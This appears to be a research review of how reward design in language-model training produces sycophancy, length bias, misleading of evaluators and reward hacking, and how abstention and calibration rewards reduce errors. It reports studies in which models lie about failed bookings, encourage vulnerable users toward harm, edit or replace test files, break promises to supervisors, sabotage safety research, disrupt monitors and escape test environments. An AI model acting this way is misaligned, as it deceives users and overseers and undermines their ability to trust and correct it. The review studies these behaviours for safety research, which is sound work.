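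This is good evidence that sycophancy doesn't need an approval reward. It is weaker evidence about the effects of optimising heavily for such a reward, because these models learned directly from comparisons instead of training against a reward model. Example answers can also introduce human approval indirectly, since developers often take them from earlier chatbots trained on human feedback. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a related experiment in which imitating warmer conversations, without preference training, made five models about 40% more likely to affirm users' false beliefs.

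Researchers disagree about the origins of sycophancy partly because they treat different behaviours as one. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. When a question came with a claim such as "I think the answer is B", even the base models shifted towards B, and they shifted more when the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable source. But when someone objected to an answer the model had already given, base models largely kept it, while every later version dropped its answer more often than its base model did. If the objection named an alternative, most of the later versions gave up firmly held answers nearly as readily as loosely held ones.

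Yang and colleagues found instead that base models gave way under pressure more often than their later versions. Their test used up to four increasingly forceful rebuttals, though, which is a different kind of pressure from a bare objection. Neither study isolates human approval as the cause of giving way. In Yao and colleagues' tests, the later versions had also learned from example answers.

### Longer answers and other matters of style

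Length is an easier bias to measure than sycophancy. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter models on three sets of preference data: people's comparisons of answers to questions (WebGPT), upvotes on technical answers (Stack), and comparisons generated by AI (RLCD). They compared the rewards for answers of similar length before and after training, to see how much of the gain came from something other than length. They then repeated the training with a reward based only on how close an answer came to a target length.

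| Data | Average length before and after, in tokens | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate, ordinary reward | Win rate, length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100, 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203, 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59, 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

To compute the win rates, AI models imitating human annotators compared answers with those from the model before reinforcement learning. These judges may like long answers too, but that can't fully explain the results. On WebGPT, the length-only model's answers averaged 118 tokens, while the longest of eight answers from the original model averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discouraged padding and repetition, so the model reached the target length by being more descriptive.

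"A Long Way to Go" (Singhal et al., 2023) identified the reward models as the main source of the bias toward longer answers. On the WebGPT dataset, the correlation between score and length was 0.72. Balancing the training data by length removed the correlation, but it also cut the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than chance. The reward model had apparently learned little from those comparisons apart from length.

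Reward models can also exaggerate weak tendencies in people's choices. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to add length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness while trying to keep everything else the same. Reward models and AI judges disagreed with the majority of human raters in 39.4% of cases, and for jargon and vagueness the reward models disagreed more than half the time. In a sample of the reward models' training data, people had picked the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one of the two contained it, a small preference but enough for a model to learn from.

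People chose the flattering version about half the time, and the reward models were close to that. Leading chatbots acting as judges chose it roughly 75–85% of the time. These figures suggest that replacing people with an AI judge can make the bias worse, although Shapira and colleagues see their own results as a reason to rely more on rules and AI feedback.

Adding training pairs in which the embellished answer was rejected reduced the disagreement from 39.4% to 32.5%, but Bharadwaj and colleagues didn't test whether a chatbot trained on the repaired reward improves. Repairs can also go too far. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that an older reward model favoured wordy answers to mathematics problems, while some of the best recent ones penalised them. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a 2025 study in which two fixes for length bias more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where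 people wanted the longer answer.

### Approval without correctness

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on human feedback makes a model's errors harder to spot. In their reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. They used two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on such arguments and the other on votes on chatbot answers in general. In a programming task, they rewarded the model when its code passed the two easiest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had found that human evaluators mostly wrote a few simple tests.

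New evaluators then judged answers from before and after training, with three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program. Correctness barely improved in any of the three set-ups, but approval rose, and so did the share of wrong answers that people accepted:

| Task and reward | Rise in approval, in points | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
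| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained reading models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that was hard to check by eye but often passed every test the evaluators wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead of human approval, the models improved and their errors misled people far less often.

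Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later examined the code and reported in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2025) that neither reward model for the reading task received the passage. The model in training received only a short piece from the beginning, which by GPT-4o's estimate was too little to answer 86–88% of the questions. A model without the text it needs can't learn to answer correctly, so it can raise its score only by sounding correct.

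The researchers repeated the training with the general reward model, this time with full passages, a newer language model and written reasoning before each answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they removed the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text explains most of the failure to improve, and the older model or the lack of reasoning may explain the rest.

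Wen and colleagues replied that limited information is a realistic feature of human evaluation, but they don't mention these limits in their paper. I think the measurements of people still count, because evaluators did accept many more wrong answers after training. But the reading experiment no longer supports the claim that ordinary training on human feedback has this effect. Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the human study. The programming task had a milder version of the flaw, with about 30% of problem descriptions cut short, but its reward came from an automatic check designed to imitate people, not from human approval.

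### Ratings from the users themselves

Unlike paid raters, users have a stake in the conversations they judge, and some may reward a chatbot for helping them do something harmful. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama 3 8B, a safety-trained model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users played by other language models.

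Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In one task the assistant's booking tool failed, but the user couldn't see the error and tended to give bad ratings for bad news. The assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip. In a therapy task, it learned to encourage users who wanted to do things like take drugs or steal.

The researchers then had only some of the therapy users reward such encouragement, and gave these users descriptions implying that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when these users made up 2% of the total, the model learned to encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Treating the two groups differently earns the highest reward. The behaviour barely showed on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, which don't contain the cues that triggered it.

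The remedies were unreliable. Mixing in ordinary safety data, up to 75% of the total, improved safety test scores but did little to reduce the harm. Using another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some tasks. In the booking task it stopped the assistant from lying about success, but the assistant then steered more users away from booking, which is harder to detect. Harmful behaviour also increased in larger models, up to 27 billion parameters.

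The researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad conduct, so the experiment can't show how many real users would. It does show that a small minority could be enough to teach a model bad conduct. This reason for caution about user ratings came five months before OpenAI's April 2025 update. Paid raters pose less of this risk because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge it. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but didn't test, that rewards are also more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt rates the answers, since people tend to favour replies that share their misconceptions.

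### Gains that hold up, and effects that ratings miss

Approval rewards became standard because they made models much more useful. In OpenAI's 2022 work on InstructGPT, people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to those of the original GPT-3, which was over 100 times larger. The InstructGPT models also produced less toxic text. However, the preference result measures helpfulness by approval, so it doesn't show whether the preferred answers were better or only more pleasing.

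Checks that don't depend on approval support some of the gains but not others. The clearest gain is the rise in accuracy in Chandna and colleagues' rerun, because groups of three to five readers with no time limit had decided the correct answers. The readers were careful but weren't specialists, and the result covers one task. The gains in Wen and colleagues' programming task, and most of those on WebGPT and RLCD, didn't hold up under closer checks.

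None of these checks measures what happens to people who use a chatbot for months. An evaluator with three minutes can judge whether an argument seems sound, but not whether advice turned out well or whether the user came to depend on the chatbot. Yang and colleagues cite studies that link sycophantic models to greater dependence, overconfidence and more extreme attitudes, all of which develop after the user has given a rating. Williams and colleagues tried training over conversations of up to ten steps and saw no more harm than with one or two steps, but the training was too unstable to show whether training over longer conversations is more dangerous.

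## Experiments that reward passing automatic checks

A person may accept a wrong answer because it sounds confident or agrees with them. A unit test is unaffected by flattery, gives the same result every time, and takes little enough computing to score millions of attempts. Developers therefore now use automatic checks to reward much of the training in mathematics and programming, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. However, a check can test for something much narrower than what the developer wants.

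### What a test leaves out

Suppose a shop wants a function that computes a product's average rating, and the model writes this:

```python
def average(ratings):
    return sorted(ratings)[len(ratings) // 2]
```

The three tests use the ratings 4 and 4; 1, 3 and 5; and a single 2. The expected averages are 4, 3 and 2. The function passes all three tests and earns the full reward, but it returns the middle rating instead of the average. A product with three five-star ratings and one one-star rating gets a 5, when the average is 4. The model may have made an honest mistake or found a shortcut. The reward is the same either way, so training makes such programs more likely.

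More test cases would expose this function, but they don't help when the model can access the tests, as coding agents often can because the tests are files on the same machine. The agent can write a program that stops early and reports success, or it can edit the file that holds the expected answers. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) presents a small environment in which a model can either solve a mathematical puzzle or tamper with the program that checks the solution. Because the researchers know both the true reward and the proxy, they can count the cheating exactly, which is rarely possible on real tasks.

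Models differ in how readily they exploit automatic tests. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that a GPT-OSS model (one of OpenAI's open models) exploited the tests in about 25% of cases without being asked to look for exploits, while a Qwen model did so in under 5%.

### From cheating on code to other misconduct

A model that cheats on programming tests writes bad programs. Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, November 2025) examined whether such a model also behaves worse in other situations. The researchers use "emergent misalignment" to mean broad misconduct that appears after narrow training.

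The researchers started with a base model and told it about ways to pass coding tests without solving the problem. They did this either in its instructions or by training it further on synthetic documents (invented articles and papers describing the tricks). They then trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks from Claude's development, where the tricks worked.

The reward scored only whether code passed its tests, and the model learned to cheat, as expected. At the same point in training, its misconduct rose sharply on every evaluation the researchers ran, according to IBTimes UK's report *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*. It pretended to share its developers' aims, cooperated with malicious people and sabotaged safety research, though nobody had trained it to do any of these things.

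*School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor and colleagues, 2025) found a similar spread without reinforcement learning. According to *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (Yudelson and Ivanov, 2026), Taylor and colleagues trained models to imitate short conversations, many unrelated to computers, in which an assistant games its grader. The models went on to cheat on new tasks, including more realistic and more serious ones, though only some also misbehaved in other ways. Because the training used no reward, part of the spread must come from what a model infers about itself from examples of cheating. The same may happen in reinforcement learning, where the examples are the model's own successful attempts.

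### Attempts to repeat the result

Outsiders don't have Anthropic's tasks or models, so for *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) rebuilt the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models and a set of competitive programming problems. They left three loopholes in the tests and kept only problems hard enough that honest attempts usually failed.

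When the instructions described the tricks and told the models not to use them, all four models learned to use them anyway in most runs. When the models knew the tricks only from synthetic documents, the two Olmo models learned to cheat and the two GPT-OSS models didn't. The Olmo models, trained twice each, then gave misaligned responses at these rates:

| Model and run | General questions | Questions about AI alignment | Chance to disrupt a monitor | Chance to frame a colleague |
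|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first | 2.5% | 5.5% | 4% | 65% |
| Olmo 7B, second | 3.5% | 7.5% | 10% | 39% |
| Olmo 32B, first | 2.1% | 1.5% | 9% | 25% |
| Olmo 32B, second | 2.7% | 1.5% | 15% | 15% |

Most of the increase came from the test about framing a colleague. (The published averages are lower than this table suggests. They equal the sum of the four rates divided by six, although the researchers had dropped two of the original six tests.)

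Golechha and colleagues also trained control models on the same tasks with the loopholes closed. The larger Olmo model misbehaved significantly more than its control. The evidence for the smaller one is weaker, because its control also became slightly more prone to misconduct. In two of the four models, misconduct rose after training on the documents, before any reinforcement learning. Anthropic had seen no such effect in its own model.

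In some of these runs, models trained with the KL penalty cheated about as often as those trained without it, but their written reasoning more often described an honest attempt at the problem. This may be because the penalty applies to every token, so it discourages changes to the reasoning as well as the code and keeps the reasoning close to what the reference policy would have written. The comparison uses very few runs, but if the result holds up, a penalty meant to keep a model near its old behaviour could make cheating harder to notice.

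Golechha and colleagues suspected that three loopholes were too few, because a model can memorise three tricks. They argued that a wide variety might force it to learn something more general and so lead to more misconduct. Yudelson and Ivanov trained GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, on a much more varied set of coding tasks and let the models discover the loopholes themselves. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before cheating, and sometimes replaced the program that ran the tests with one that always reported success.

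However, both models showed almost no misconduct on Anthropic's six tests, apart from one test that Kimi K2.5 sometimes failed even before training. This result counts against the idea that more variety brings more misconduct, but the two experiments also differed in other ways. Yudelson and Ivanov used no synthetic documents, and they suggest that such documents may teach a model to associate cheating with a malicious character. The choice of models can't fully explain the result, since both became broadly misaligned when trained to imitate bad examples.

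### Permission to take the shortcut

If a model misbehaves because it has come to see itself as a cheat, then permission to take the shortcut should help, because the model could write the same code without disobeying anyone. Researchers call this inoculation prompting. During training, developers add a sentence to the instructions saying that exploiting the tests is acceptable, and they leave it out when they use the model.

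In Anthropic's study, giving the model permission to cheat worked very well. According to *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, a commentary on the paper, the model still learned to cheat, but the cheating no longer spread to other conduct. Preventing the cheating and adding varied safety training also worked. Permission made a difference even though the reward and the rewarded behaviour stayed the same, so what a model learns depends on the instructions that accompany the task as well as on the reward function.

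Later results are less encouraging. Golechha and colleagues trained Olmo 7B with six versions of the instructions, ranging from a request to cheat to a statement that cheating is misaligned. The model learned to cheat under all six, and on two tests the versions that permitted cheating produced the most misconduct, the reverse of what Anthropic found. Each version was run only once, so this reversal may be chance. Yudelson and Ivanov told their models that cheating was terrible and that they must never do it. Reward fell for a while, then recovered as the models went back to cheating, and their conduct elsewhere hardly changed. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that training on synthetic documents does not protect a model against the spread of misconduct either.

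Another approach is to detect cheating and withhold the reward. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* (2026) compared penalties for detected cheating with instructions that permitted cheating, using a small model that could overwrite its own tests. The best methods performed about as well as training in an environment without the loophole. But penalties depend on a detector, which then becomes part of the proxy reward.

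### A habit or a goal?

A model that has learned to edit test files may have picked up a habit that worked, or it may have learned to find out what the grader rewards and do that. The second possibility, called reward-seeking, matters more because it would carry over to tasks where the habit is useless. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can skip difficult tests out of habit, without considering reward, and that a reward-seeker can behave well while the grader rewards good behaviour.

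Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that people should expect reward training to produce habits. If a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a can, each press strengthens whatever the robot was doing at the time, such as recognising trash and picking it up. The robot may later work out that the button causes the reward, but training has never strengthened any plan to reach the button, so the robot has no particular reason to seize it.

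Turner disputes the common argument that training must produce systems that want reward because it selects for systems that get a lot of it. Turner argues that training selects just as strongly for everything that goes along with reward. If the goal in a maze is always the only red object, a system that seeks red objects scores as well as one that seeks reward. Similarly, evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet most people have other main aims.

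By Turner's demanding definition, a "reward optimizer" must reliably choose getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. In the essay, Turner allows that some systems could become reward optimizers, most directly if they already think about reward when they act, because training would then strengthen those thoughts. Turner also reports not having analysed systems that begin as pretrained language models.

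A language model reads about graders and reinforcement learning during pretraining, so it can think about them from its first attempt at a task. Suppose that in 100 attempts at a task with a loophole, the model thinks about the grader in 10 and passes 9 of those, and passes 45 of the other 90. Thoughts about the grader appear in 10% of all attempts but in 17% of the successful ones (9 of 54), which training strengthens. On a task without a loophole, where both kinds of attempt pass half the time, the share among successful attempts is also 10%. Turner's own account of how reward works therefore predicts some reward-seeking in language models whose training tasks have loopholes.

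Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* gives another reason to expect models to learn a general motive to score well. Training strengthens a trick for one kind of test only on tasks of that kind, but it can strengthen "do what scores well" on every task. This is an argument about what training favours, and the essay says such motives are far from certain to arise.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

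Ordinary tests can't show whether a model is doing what its developers want or what the grader rewards, because both lead to the same behaviour whenever the developers and the grader agree. Telling the model in its instructions that they disagree doesn't work well either, because a capable model may recognise the test and choose the answer that will look good.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, therefore changed what models believed. The team, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, worked as follows:

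1. Take two copies of a model and train each on thousands of synthetic documents about what different parties want. For one copy, the grader rewards double quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership wants single ones. For the other copy, the preferences are reversed.
2. Give both copies ordinary programming tasks that mention neither party.
3. Compare how often each copy uses double quotation marks.

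If $G$ is the grader, $D$ the developer and $f$ the feature, the measure is

$$\text{gap}=\text{rate}_f(G\text{ wants }f,\ D\text{ doesn't})-\text{rate}_f(D\text{ wants }f,\ G\text{ doesn't})$$

A positive gap means the grader's preferences have more influence than the developer's. The two sets of preferences must conflict because, in early trials with only one party, a model that learned that the grader liked a certain style often generalized that preference to everyone else, so following the grader looked the same as serving the user.

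The team applied this to four checkpoints (saved versions) of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, taken from a reinforcement learning run that was meant to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 kinds of coding task, the gap in favour of the grader grew during the run, whether the other party was the users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. The growth was clear on some tasks and uncertain on others. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set two of those other parties against each other, so the later checkpoints had not just become better at absorbing documents.

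The team then replaced quotation marks with honesty. In this task the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain tool, and it can't finish the work without that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
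| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before it saw any documents, so little of the 87% can be blamed on a bad belief about the grader. Believing that the grader rewards honesty did change its behaviour, making it give up the task in 91% of attempts even though the leadership supposedly wanted it finished. This comes close to Turner's test, since the model chose the grader's approval over completing the task. The result may have other causes, though, because the documents also drew attention to honesty in general, and the model may have been somewhat inclined to keep promises anyway.

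The same method found a larger gap in models trained to cheat. Redwood Research had trained versions of GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5 that earned reward by modifying their test files. On short programming tasks where the models chose between two ways of writing a loop, the average gap in favour of the grader was 33 percentage points in the original GPT-OSS model and 86 in the version trained to cheat. In Kimi K2.5 it rose only from 2 to 15. The documents never mentioned the tricks these models had learned, so a habit of editing test files can't explain the change. The strength of the motive is less clear, because a model gives up nothing by following the grader's preference for one kind of loop.

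Yudelson and Ivanov started from the same two base models but found a weaker drive to seek reward. Their trained models sought reward more than the untrained ones, but mostly where the scoring was obvious or the task resembled their training. In a maze task, a model could search the files for the scoring rule and exploit it. It rarely looked, though it exploited the rule when it did. A model that cared mainly about reward would presumably have searched harder. Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that the models had learned a set of tricks and "some light drive" to use them.

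These results fit Turner's account of how reward works better than they fit his forecast. Training strengthened whatever led to reward, and in these models that included attention to the grader. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking by how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader. They don't claim that the models value reward for its own sake, and their definition would also cover a model that pleases its grader for another reason, such as avoiding further changes to itself.

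The method also has weaknesses. The team had to revise the documents and training many times before the beliefs reliably affected behaviour, so a small gap in a new model could simply mean that the documents hadn't worked. The tasks were mostly short, and the finding that the gap grows during training comes from a single run.

### Models built to misbehave

Researchers deliberately made most of the models in these experiments misbehave. Such models are called "model organisms", by analogy with the mice that biologists study to learn about people. One use for them is testing whether a method can correctly measure a model's aims when those aims are already known. Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of GPT-OSS 120B, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership, and checked whether their method could tell which was which. It could on short programming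 tasks, but on three other kinds of task, the version trained to please users still slightly favoured the grader. The team attributes this to weak training, which is plausible because the original model already favoured the grader.

To judge how much such a model can teach us about ordinary ones, Golechha and colleagues suggest asking whether it came to misbehave in a way that could plausibly happen in real training. By that standard, a model trained to imitate written examples of cheating is weak evidence about a commercial chatbot. Anthropic's 2025 model is better evidence because it was trained on real tasks, but it had received hints about the tricks.

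In an experiment described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic trained an Opus-sized model on 80 of its own training environments that either a model had exploited in an earlier run or reviewers had found to be exploitable. The resulting model was strongly motivated to score well. In simulations, where another language model made up the result of every action, it broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. It was also willing to give dangerous advice to satisfy a grader and to tamper with its own reward function. Such tampering is the kind of behaviour that Turner's essay described as unlikely.

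In the cybersecurity simulations, the model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less than the trained model. This is good evidence that training on the 80 environments caused the change. But the comparison doesn't separate the effect of cheating from that of the extra reinforcement learning, which Golechha and colleagues did by using controls with closed loopholes. It also doesn't establish how often ordinary training has this result, because a normal run mixes flawed tasks with many sound ones, and developers try to remove the flawed ones. Anthropic also found that training on tasks designed to teach good conduct can greatly reduce both cheating and reward-seeking.

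The o3 checkpoints are different because they came from a real capabilities run and weren't built to misbehave. They mainly lacked safety training. Højmark and colleagues worry that safety training might only teach such a model what graders reward in safety tests, so that it would pass the tests but behave differently where it expected no grader. They didn't repeat the measurement on a version of o3 with safety training, so the size of the gap in the released model is unknown.

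## Experiments that reward admitting ignorance

If "I don't know" earns no points, a model can score higher on average by guessing, and training experiments show that models learn to guess. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four open models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, awarding 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. They then gave the models problems with no answer and told them to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know.

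In one of these problems, someone writes consecutive positive integers on a blackboard and erases one, and the remaining numbers average 35 7/17. The original problem says the integers start at 1, which makes the erased number 7. Without that detail, many answers fit. A model trained in the ordinary way assumed there were 18 integers and answered 37.

On 600 unanswerable word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused to answer 30% of the time before training and 8% afterwards. The other three models refused at most 1% of the time after training. None of the four had refused often before training.

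Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions and gave the point for answering "I don't know" to those. The same Qwen model now refused 85% of the unanswerable word problems and 99% of unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located. Its accuracy on school mathematics fell from 90% to 85%. The smallest model hardly changed until unanswerable problems made up 30% of its training problems.

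The 99% result came from a test that contained only unanswerable questions, so it doesn't measure whether the model still answers factual questions it knows. The new reward also gave no credit for "I don't know" on answerable problems, so the model could still gain reward by guessing at hard ones.

### A penalty for wrong answers

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TruthRL*, separated wrong answers from abstentions with a three-way reward:

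$$r=\begin{cases}+1&\text{right answer}\\0&\text{"I don't know"}\\-1&\text{wrong answer}\end{cases}$$

The training algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of answers to each question and makes an answer more likely if its reward is above the group's average. Suppose a group of eight contains six wrong answers and two abstentions. If right answers earn +1 and everything else earns −1, all eight score the same and the model learns nothing from them. With the three-way reward, which gives abstentions 0, the average is −0.75, so the abstentions become more likely. Abstentions score above average whenever wrong answers outnumber right ones, so the reward favors answering only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right.

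Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and supplied web pages with each question. Before this training, the model answered 43.5% of the test questions incorrectly. Training on right-or-wrong rewards reduced this only to 39.5%, while the three-way reward reduced it to 19.4%. On a subset of hard questions that almost no method could answer, the model trained on the three-way reward abstained 84.5% of the time, while the one trained on right-or-wrong rewards answered incorrectly nearly every time.

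A developer can also tune the reward for abstaining. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, kept +1 and −1 for right and wrong answers and varied the reward $a$ for "I don't know". Answering then pays only if the chance of being right exceeds $(1+a)/2$. They tested two small models on four-option questions from medical entrance exams:

| Reward for "I don't know" | Chance of being right needed to answer | Abstentions, Granite 2B | Abstentions, Qwen 4B |
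|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 7% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 78% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 100% | 41% |

In the first row, even a blind guess among four options loses nothing on average, so neither model had any reason to abstain. In the last row, Granite abstained on every question, although it got 46.8% of them right when it didn't have the option to abstain.

The same method failed on open-ended mathematics for a different reason. Granite answered "I don't know" in only 0.03% of its attempts before training, so the reward had almost no abstentions to reinforce, and the model never abstained after training. When the researchers first trained it to imitate examples, 30% of which were answered "I don't know", it learned to abstain. Wrong answers then fell from 54% to 26%, and right answers from 46% to 35%.

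### Rewards that depend on confidence

Another approach leaves the model answering every question and rewards it for stating its confidence honestly. In the reward that Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, proposed, $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $c$ is the model's stated confidence from 0 to 1:

$$r=y-(c-y)^2$$

The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of the quality of forecasts. A wrong answer costs 0.81 points if the model was 90% confident, but only 0.01 if it was 10% confident. If the answer has a probability $q$ of being right, the average reward is

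$$q^2-(c-q)^2$$

The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating how likely it is. Not every scoring rule that rewards honest confidence has this effect. With a logarithmic penalty instead of the squared one, an answer with a 50% chance of being right would score −0.19 on average. The model would do better by deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence, which would score 0.

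Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions accompanied by paragraphs of text, with some of the relevant paragraphs removed. They measured calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. Ordinary training left a gap of 37 percentage points. The new reward cut it to 3, with almost the same accuracy (62.1%, compared with 63.0% for ordinary training). Asking the ordinarily trained model to reason about its uncertainty only reduced its gap to 34 points, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

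On six other sets of questions, ordinary training widened the gap from 40 points to 46, and the new reward narrowed it to 21. These models still gave their wrong answers instead of withholding them, so a user or a program has to discard low-confidence answers to avoid the wrong ones.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CalibraRL*, combined confidence with abstention:

$$r=\begin{cases}(2y-1)-\tfrac12(c-y)^2&\text{for an answer}\\[2pt]\tfrac12(2Q-1)&\text{for "I don't know"}\end{cases}$$

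Here $c$ is the average probability the model gave to the tokens it wrote, not a number stated in its output. $Q$ is the probability, estimated from the other answers in the group, that the model gets this question right less than half the time. If one of those answers is right and five are wrong, $Q$ is 0.94 and abstaining earns 0.44 points. If five are right and one is wrong, abstaining loses 0.44 points.

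*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also made the credit for abstaining depend on how often the model's attempts at a question succeed. This method beat the three-way reward on only 17 of 31 test sets.

### A confidence target in the prompt

Damani et al.'s reward lets users choose their own confidence cut-off, but something outside the model has to apply it. The rewards that let a model abstain set a single risk tolerance during training. He et al. wanted one model that would itself follow whatever standard the user set, such as "answer only if you are at least 90% sure". Wu et al. had earlier put a target $p$ in each prompt and deducted $p/(1-p)$ points for a wrong answer, but the model's behavior did not change with the target.

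He and colleagues traced the failure to a detail of GRPO. After subtracting the group's average reward, the algorithm divides by the standard deviation. In the earlier group of six wrong answers and two abstentions, a penalty of 1 therefore becomes −0.58 for each wrong answer and +1.73 for each abstention. A penalty of 9 gives the same results, because the standard deviation is also nine times as large. Most groups contained only one or two different rewards, so the size of the penalty had little effect on training.

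They removed the division. That exposed the model to huge penalties at high targets, which made training unstable, so they also multiplied every reward by a factor:

$$r=(1-p)^b\times\begin{cases}1&\text{right answer}\\-p/(1-p)&\text{wrong answer}\\0&\text{"I don't know"}\end{cases}$$

The factor changes the size of the rewards but not the threshold $p$. As $b$ rises from 0 to 1 during training, the rewards at a 90% target shrink from +1 to +0.1 for a right answer and from −9 to −0.9 for a wrong one. The large early penalties teach the model to distinguish targets, and the smaller later ones keep training stable.

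This partly worked. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, a 4-billion-parameter model went from abstaining on about 19% of questions to about 49%, and the accuracy of its answers rose from about 68% to 81%. On average, its accuracy was still 9 points below the highest target. He and colleagues also compared their method with Damani and colleagues' reward, discarding answers whose stated confidence was below the target. On a score that counts both errors and lost answers, their method did better with a 30-billion-parameter model and worse with the 4-billion-parameter one.

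### Errors avoided and answers lost

The table shows these results alongside those from *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which tested the three-way reward on factual questions without supplying documents. "Ordinary" means reinforcement learning on a right-or-wrong reward.

| Study, model and test | Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues, Llama 8B, CRAG with web pages | None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
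| | Ordinary | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| | Three-way reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| *KARL*, Llama 8B, Natural Questions | None | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% |
| | Ordinary | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0% |
| | Three-way reward | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% |
| Damani and colleagues, Qwen 7B, HotpotQA | Ordinary | 63.0% | 37.0% | Not an option |
| | Reward for stated confidence | 62.1% | 37.9% | Not an option |
| Jha and colleagues, Qwen 4B, medical exams | None | 65.4% | 27.3% | 7.3% |
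| | 0.3 for abstaining | 48.0% | 10.3% | 41.0% |
| He and colleagues, Qwen 4B, eight tests | Target of 10% | about 55% | about 26% | about 19% |
| | Target of 90% | about 41% | about 10% | about 49% |
| Zhang and colleagues, Llama 8B, three tests with Wikipedia passages | None | 32.9% | 30.7% | 36.5% |
| | Ordinary | 53.8% | 46.1% | 0.1% |
| | Three-way reward | 42.2% | 20.3% | 37.5% |
| | CalibraRL | 36.0% | 14.2% | 49.8% |

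Rows from different studies aren't comparable, because the studies used different questions, documents and graders. Jha and colleagues used about 100 test questions, so one question moves their results by about one percentage point. The figures for He and colleagues are approximate because they come from multiplying averages. Both of their rows describe the same trained model.

Ordinary training nearly eliminated abstention wherever the model had the option. The share of wrong answers rose by half in Zhang and colleagues' tests, but it fell in the other two studies because the models also learned to answer more questions correctly.

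The number of right answers lost in avoiding wrong ones varied a great deal. Compared with ordinary training, Wei and colleagues' reward reduced wrong answers by 20 points and right answers by less than 4. The same reward in *KARL* reduced wrong answers by 32 points and right answers by 21. Jha and colleagues' Qwen model gave about 17 points fewer of each, which is worthwhile only if avoiding a wrong answer matters more than keeping a right one.

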